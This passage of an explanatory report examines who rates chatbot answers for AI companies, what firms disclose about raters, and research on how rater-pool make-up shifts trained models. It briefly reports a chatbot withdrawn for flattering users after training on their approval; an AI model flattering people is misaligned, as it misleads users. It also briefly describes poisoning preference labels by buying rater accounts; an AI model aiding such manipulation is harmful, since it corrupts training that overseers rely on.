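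Meta's page about its training data covers much the same topics. It says that where the data has labels, they "might show things like sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings". This single description addresses the law's provision on labels for all of Meta's models. Someone might argue that a vendor is a "source" of the labels it sells, which would force companies to describe their vendors, but companies can also satisfy the wording with broad categories. The law does not cover the raters themselves under any reading.

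### What came out through leaks

Most of what the public knows about current vendors and instructions comes from documents the companies didn't mean to publish. Reporters learned Mercor's client list, the rules for comparing Claude Code's answers and the details of OpenAI's project with the bankers from such documents.

In July 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet that Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. It listed websites that workers training Claude could use and others they had to avoid, including the New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that the vendor had made the document without its involvement and that it hadn't known the document existed until then.

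If that is right, the spreadsheet shows that a vendor wrote rules that shaped Claude's training data, and that Anthropic couldn't have disclosed them. A developer can answer the Index's question about instructions accurately only if it knows what its raters are told, but raters may work from a different document than the one the company gave its vendor.

Leaks are a poor substitute for disclosure because they are accidental, cover one project at a time, and reveal instructions and pay far more often than who did the work. No leaked document has yet given the ages, sexes or education of a whole pool of preference raters. Leaks can also harm raters, as when Scale's spreadsheets exposed assessments of individual contractors.

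### The arguments for secrecy

Competition is the reason for secrecy with the most evidence behind it, including the clients who left Scale after Meta invested in it. Rivals could even guess a company's plans from its raters' country, for example if it suddenly hired thousands of raters in Indonesia. Competition is a good reason to keep instructions and current projects secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold average pay or the ages and education of the previous year's raters. Large AI companies also share vendors, and the press has named many of them, so a vendor's identity is often already known.

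Google's security argument also has some merit. Someone who knew which vendor supplied its labels could get hired there, or buy a rater's account, and systematically choose bad answers. People do trade rater accounts, so this is plausible, although one person's labels would have to get past the vendor's checks and outweigh everyone else's. But GlobalLogic's work on Gemini has been in the news since 2024, so an attacker can already find out where to apply, and learning that 60% of the raters are women wouldn't help.

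Contracts can also limit disclosure. Surge has declined to discuss its arrangements because its clients demand confidentiality, and a client can say that the details belong to the vendor. As the customer, an AI company has more control over this than it may admit, because it can ask for a clause that lets it publish totals. On a related question in the Index, IBM said that its contract with one data supplier forbade it to disclose the payment terms, and the scorers gave it the point. The answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI include no such statement about raters.

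None of the five companies cited raters' privacy as a reason for withholding information about them, though it is a fair concern in a small pool. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's contractors included nationalities with one person each, and a colleague could have worked out who the Zimbabwean was. OpenAI limited the harm by publishing each trait separately, so that nobody could look up the Zimbabwean's age. A company with several thousand raters can protect them more easily, because it can merge any group with fewer than, say, ten people into "other". Companies can address privacy by publishing totals carefully, so it isn't much of a reason to publish nothing.

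Companies may also withhold details about raters to avoid being ruled the raters' employer. Publishing raters' instructions, minimum pay and selection criteria would give evidence to workers seeking such a ruling, and officials have ruled that Alphabet was the employer of some of its contract staff. No company has cited this risk as a reason, and it may play no part, but it would explain why companies publish principles for vendors more readily than facts about the people those vendors hire.

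The table lists the main public answers from four companies, with their dates. A dash means no public answer is known. The last column lists sources of better or newer information, though that information is rarely specific to one model's raters.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which vendors? | Upwork and Scale AI (2022); "our vendors" (2026) | Upwork and Mechanical Turk (2022); "data work platforms" (2025) | Says GlobalLogic's raters are Hitachi's employees (2025) | "External vendor networks" (2026) | Mercor's investor documents; reporters |
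| Which countries? | Nationalities of 18 contractors (2022) | United States (2022) | United States, for LaMDA's safety raters (2022) | — | Job listings; interviews with workers |
| What pay? | "Fair compensation", no figure (2025) | At least $16 an hour (2025) | A living-wage guideline, no figure (2025) | — | Job listings; the union's survey; lawsuits |
| What age, sex and education? | 19 replies (2022) | 143 replies (2022) | Survey of LaMDA's raters (2022) | — | Scale's survey of 914 Outlier annotators |
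| How selected? | Screening test (2022); "experienced professionals" (2026) | Quality of conversations (2022) | — | Language and agreement test (2023) | Vendors' help pages; workers' accounts |

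## Whether the make-up of a rater pool matters

Most raters have degrees and few are over 65, but the make-up of the pool affects a chatbot's users only if other people would have chosen different answers. Suppose a user asks whether a couple should live together before marrying. Answer X leaves the decision to the couple, and answer Y advises them to wait. In one group of raters 80% prefer X, and in another only 30% do.

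Let w be the first group's share of the labels, and let a and b be the rates at which the two groups prefer X. The whole pool then prefers X at the rate:

w·a + (1 − w)·b

Suppose one group of raters prefers X to Y 80% of the time and a second group does so 30% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the labels, the pool prefers X 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). If it supplies 30%, the rate falls to 45% and the pool prefers Y. The preference changes when the first group's share of the labels is (0.5 − b)/(a − b), where a and b are the rates at which the first and second groups prefer X. Here that share is 40%. The result depends on each group's share of the labels, which can differ greatly from its share of the raters. For example, about 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's early data.

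The reward model is trained on the pool's combined choices, with no record of who made each one. Training sets the gap between its scores for X and Y to match the pool's rate p, so the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 0.85 for the first pool and −0.20 for the second.

Training the chatbot on these scores can turn a narrow majority into a near-certain answer. In theory, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving X over Y by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The last column below assumes that β is 0.1 and that the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training.

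| First group's share of labels | Pool prefers X | Reward gap, X minus Y | Chatbot gives X after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0.85 | More than 99.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

With a stronger penalty, at β = 1, the chatbot would match the pool's 70% or 45%. Real training doesn't reach the theoretical result exactly, but with a weak penalty most users get the majority's answer, even if the majority was small.

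When a rater pool is made up of two groups, the mix doesn't affect the overall result if both groups prefer an answer at the same rate. It also can't change which answer wins if most raters in each group prefer the same one. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other prefer answer X, most raters in any mix of the two will prefer X. Many comparisons are probably like this, for example when one answer ignores the question.

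Instructions can have the same effect. If the company tells raters to mark down moral advice that the user didn't ask for, both groups should choose X nearly every time, provided they follow the instruction. Hiring different raters would then change little, because the company has already settled the disagreement.

### Evidence that groups judge differently

POPQUORN, a dataset presented in Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), is the closest thing to a general test of whether raters' backgrounds affect their labels. It contains 45,000 judgments from 1,484 people recruited through Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one of the four tasks, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it 0.31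 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Scores didn't differ detectably by sex or level of schooling.

When 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, raters with a college degree scored the same email about 0.15 points lower than those who had finished only high school.

These gaps are small on a five-point scale, and they wouldn't necessarily change preference labels, which differ between groups only when the groups rank the answers differently. A group that rates every comment 0.29 points more offensive than everyone else does still puts any two comments in the same order.

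Pei and Jurgens found that White participants' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with an older set of labels for the same comments, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. They concluded that the older labels might largely reflect the views of White annotators.

But a pool that matches the US population has far more White than Black raters, so the White average for each comment comes from more ratings and is less noisy. Individual raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29). The average of n ratings has a reliability of about nα/(1 + (n − 1)α), which is 0.71 for six ratings and 0.29 for one. If a typical comment had six ratings from White participants and one from a Black participant, noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71), or about 0.42, so the difference in the number of raters could explain the whole gap.

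*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found differences that are harder to attribute to noise. The researchers asked volunteers around the world whether actions such as telling a woman what to do are socially acceptable, then compared the replies with a published dataset and two AI models, one of them GPT-4. Replies from people who had lived longest in Latin America correlated with the dataset and the models at 0.41 to 0.47. For people from the Baltic countries, the correlations were 0.71 to 0.73, although they had supplied half as many judgments. Overall, the datasets and models agreed most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. For GPT-4, this could come from its internet training text rather than from its raters.

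Comparing models before and after RLHF gives more direct evidence of the raters' influence. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models moved toward the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people after RLHF, and reflected those of older and religious adults less. This shift fits what is known about raters' ages and schooling, but it also fits the likely views of the people who wrote the instructions, and the comparison can't separate the two influences.

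### Letting different people choose or train the model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the choice of chatbot depends on who is choosing. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. Participants described themselves in a survey and then talked to chatbots. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no rules for what made a reply good and steered most conversations toward personal values or controversial topics. PRISM therefore probably shows larger differences between people than everyday chatbot questions would.

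The ranking of the 21 models depended on where participants came from. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among people from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among people from Asia. Rankings also varied considerably between random groups of 100 participants, so some of the regional differences are probably due to chance.

The researchers then simulated small groups each choosing its favorite model for everybody. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the US census, or 100 people who were all male, all White or all 45 and over. They checked how well each group's choice suited different people.

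Smaller groups tended to choose worse models for the population, and 100 men chose worse than 100 people from the full sample. But 100 White participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative 100 did, while leaving non-White people worse off, so a good average can hide a loss for a minority.

No single model suited most people. When the most popular model appeared beside three others picked at random, American participants chose it only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

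In this test people chose among finished models, much as a company might release whichever version its raters prefer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, instead trained models on different groups' ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. For each of seven models, they then trained separate copies on different groups' ratings, for example one on liberals' ratings and another on the same number from conservatives.

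On emotional awareness, the liberal and conservative copies differed by 5.0 percentage points, and the White and Black copies by 4.7. On toxicity, the female and male copies differed by 3.4 points. Ali and colleagues call the liberal, White and female copies improvements, but that favors those groups' judgments, because the groups had disagreed about which answers were toxic or emotionally aware.

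Technical choices also mattered. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no choice. Ali and colleagues consider these effects stronger than the demographic ones, though the two sets of figures are hard to compare because one is in percentage points and the other in relative changes. Still, a company that hires a varied pool and then takes a majority vote may lose much of that variety.

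This is the most direct evidence that the make-up of a rater pool can affect a model, but the conditions made a large effect more likely because all the prompts concerned gender and the answers came from a model without safety training.

### Raters who contradict themselves

People can also disagree with themselves. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people, one participant gave scores of 100 and 0 to two near-identical requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

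Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't screen for it by hiring people of a certain age or education. It would have to ask raters similar questions more than once.

Random answers alone wouldn't reverse a large pool's verdict, because they move the pool's rate toward 50% but leave the same answer ahead. The verdicts changed because the inconsistent raters were also more lenient. Raters who were more consistent than the median scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on the 100-point scale.

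Some of that link may come from how consistency is measured. A person who scores every worrying prompt close to 100 looks perfectly consistent because their scores leave no room for contradictions. Dropping inconsistent raters could therefore amount to keeping strict ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether doing so would produce a better reward model.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that working conditions could also systematically change which answers a rater rewards. If so, two pools with identical demographics could produce different labels because one works against a short timer. No one has tested this hypothesis yet, but it would be worth testing because vendors do cut the time allowed for tasks.

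### Evidence that groups agree

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found very little difference between groups. They collected 23,000 judgments from 550 people, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. In each scenario, someone asked for advice, such as whether to book a trip to Iceland in a five-minute flash sale before checking their savings. For each scenario, ten people chose the better of two courses of action.

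The researchers counted how often each group chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled action. American and English raters both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women differed by no more than two points on any trait. The largest gap between sizable groups was six points, between raters under 35 (47% empathetic) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%). With that gap, raising one group's share of the pool from 30% to 80% would change the pool's rate by only three points.

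But these are averages over many scenarios, so opposite differences could cancel out. If Americans favored empathy in one half of the scenarios and the English in the other half, both groups could still average 42%. The result rules out a general leaning toward empathy among, say, women, but it doesn't show that the groups agreed on each question. The raters also came mainly from two culturally similar countries, so the study provides little evidence about how Filipino or Kenyan raters would compare.

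The same study tested 25 AI models. When people split evenly on a scenario, repeated answers from a single model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. Training that magnifies small majorities would produce this pattern, but other parts of training could too. The models also didn't always follow human majorities. Claude Sonnet 4 advised a manager to admit their own fear of layoffs to a panicked team, while 90% of raters would have advised hiding it.

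None of these studies examined a commercial rater pool. Most used volunteers or people recruited for research, who worked without the detailed instructions, agreement tests and repeated reviews that push commercial raters toward a common standard. Based on this evidence, a pool's make-up probably affects answers about values, offense and politics, but there is much less reason to expect an effect on questions with a clear answer. The share of a commercial project's prompts that are contested is unknown, and so is the overall effect on ChatGPT or Claude.

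### What "representative" can mean

Calling a rater pool representative means little without stating which population it matches and on which traits, because any other trait can still be badly out of proportion. PRISM's American sample matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender but not on religion, politics or education, and everyone in it had signed up to Prolific.

Coyne distinguishes representation from diversity. A diverse pool includes a wide range of people, whatever their share of the population. If a group makes up 1% of the country, a representative pool of 100 would include one member, who can't speak for the rest of the group. A diverse pool might include ten. Google's LaMDA raters, 13% of whom were Native American, were more diverse than representative.

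Outside the US and the UK, PRISM instead recruited similar numbers of people from each region. This keeps the countries with the most Prolific users from dominating, but it gives a small region about as much weight as a large one.

The size of the pool also matters. Suppose the two groups in the marriage example each make up half the population, and a company picks 40 raters at random and has each label the same number of answers. About 8% of the time, the first group's share will be below 0.4, and the reward model will learn to prefer the answer that the population as a whole rejects. With 300 raters, the chance is below one in 1,000. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors were enough to teach a model to follow instructions, but even a random group of that size could easily misrepresent the population on a divisive question.

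A company can also correct an unbalanced pool afterward by weighting the labels. If the first group supplied 80% of the labels but makes up half the population, each of its labels counts for 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each of the other group's counts for 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted share of labels preferring X is then 55%, down from 70%. Weighting requires linking labels to raters' traits, and when a group has very few raters, it magnifies their mistakes.

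### What each role asks of a pool

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and these roles require different pools. Gathering evidence about facts requires different people than gathering evidence about a community's views.

| What the raters do | Whom to hire | Is a representative pool needed? | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who make the choices the designers would | No | Whether the chatbot sounds excited or neutral |
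| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | No, though variety can help | Whether a medication dose is right |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | Yes, for a cross-section | Whether repeating offensive words from popular music is offensive |
| Decide with some authority | A random or representative group | Yes | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or refuse |

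#### Extending the designers' judgment

When raters are meant to judge as a model's designers would, it helps if they resemble the designers, because they are then likely to guess correctly what the designers would want. A representative pool would be worse, since many of its members would have to set aside their own views and apply the designers' instead.

Coyne defends this role partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks. The role also keeps responsibility clear, because the company can't blame its raters for what it asked them to reproduce. The objection is that a few designers then decide for a very large public, which Coyne says risks elitism and paternalism. Hiring different raters wouldn't answer that objection, so critics would have to challenge the designers' instructions.

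#### Giving evidence about facts

For a factual question, the company needs raters who are right more often than wrong, because a majority vote amplifies their tendency in either direction, as the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet showed. If raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because the wrong answer looks more thorough, the majority is right only 25% of the time. Adding general raters to a question about drug doses could therefore make the labels worse, even if those raters represented the public well.

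The calculation assumes independent judgments. Raters who trained on the same faulty guideline or copied the same chatbot would make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would help less.

A varied rater pool is still useful for finding potential harms. Coyne draws on the philosophical view that people in a given situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A wheelchair user, for example, is more likely to notice that an "accessible" travel plan ends at a flight of stairs. A company looking for such problems should hire a wide range of people, even if that leaves small groups overrepresented.

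#### Giving evidence about a community's views

What counts as offensive depends largely on the community, so people who rate offensiveness work like poll respondents. The pool should match the community, and disagreement among raters is part of the result. Coyne therefore advises against testing these raters with gold labels or treating low agreement as a sign of poor work. The company should also keep the percentage of raters who objected instead of reducing it to yes or no.

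The company could instead hire a few people who are good at judging what others think and ask them whether most people would find an answer offensive. This is cheaper, but the company needs a poll to check whether their judgments are accurate.

#### Deciding on the public's behalf

Raters have authority in Coyne's sense if who they are gives the company reason to follow their decision, even when the company disagrees with it. One rater hired through an advertisement does not have this authority. Coyne compares a representative group that does have it to a small legislature.

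One objection is that raters answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them decide independently. A company could do the same with raters, but ordinary rating work gives them little independence. Raters often don't know which company they are working for, and the company writes the questions and can remove people whose answers it dislikes. A legislature run this way would have little legitimacy, even if its members matched the census exactly.

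The roles also conflict, because a company that recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes those who disagree with its researchers no longer has a representative sample. If it also says the chatbot reflects the public's values, it shifts responsibility for its own choices onto the raters. Coyne describes this using the borrowed idea of "agency laundering".

### General raters and experts

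The move toward expert raters suits questions of fact. A panel of doctors doesn't need to match the public in age or politics to judge whether a dose is correct, though it may need members from several countries because medical guidelines can differ between them.

A company could ask patients to judge tone, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a frightened patient, and have doctors check the facts. Coyne recommends dividing the work this way, with a different pool for each quality, because even "helpful" combines several qualities.

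General raters aren't automatically a cross-section of the public, because vendors' recruiting and testing affect who stays in the pool. Their labels are good evidence that an answer is clear and follows instructions, since most readers would agree on that. The labels are a weak substitute for a poll on topics such as abortion or religion.

Separate pools cost more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone when the two conflict. Coyne acknowledges that this decision is itself a choice among the three roles. In practice, the company will usually make it alone.

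### Which population should the pool match?

A company that wants a representative pool still has to choose whom the pool should represent, and that choice can reverse which answer the majority prefers. Suppose the first group in the marriage example made up 80% of a chatbot's users but only 30% of the people its answers affect. A perfect sample of users would prefer X 70% of the time, while one of everyone affected would prefer it 45% of the time.

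Matching the rater pool to a chatbot's users is the natural choice for a product, and is probably right for questions of style. But it leaves out people who are affected by the chatbot without using it, such as the target of a scam message it helped write. It also gives less weight to groups the chatbot already serves badly. If older people stop using it because its answers don't suit them, their share of the next pool falls.

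A rater pool that matches a country's citizens suits questions that the country settles democratically, such as what a chatbot should say about an election. But a chatbot available in a hundred countries has no single electorate, and American raters can't settle how it should discuss Indian politics.

Everyone affected is in principle the fairest group to draw raters from, but also the hardest to sample. A pool that matched the world's adults might also vote against freedoms that many of the chatbot's users consider basic rights. Coyne allows for limits on what raters with authority may decide, but the company or a government would have to set those limits and so would regain part of the decision.

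Whatever population a company picks, demographic traits predict individual judgments poorly. In Ali and colleagues' study, people of the same sex, race or political leaning still disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44. A pool can therefore match the census on every listed trait and still miss the differences that matter for a particular question.

People may also prefer what isn't good for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm, and OpenAI had to withdraw a model that flattered users after being trained partly on their approval. A representative pool would report such preferences accurately, but the company would still have to decide whether to follow them.

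PRISM's 45% result raises the question of whether one set of answers should serve everyone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes three alternatives from Sorensen and colleagues. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, let users steer it toward a particular perspective, or vary its answers in proportion to the population's views. On the marriage question, a model taking the first approach would give the reasons for both choices, which would satisfy many people in both groups. But this approach doesn't work when the chatbot must either help with a request or refuse.
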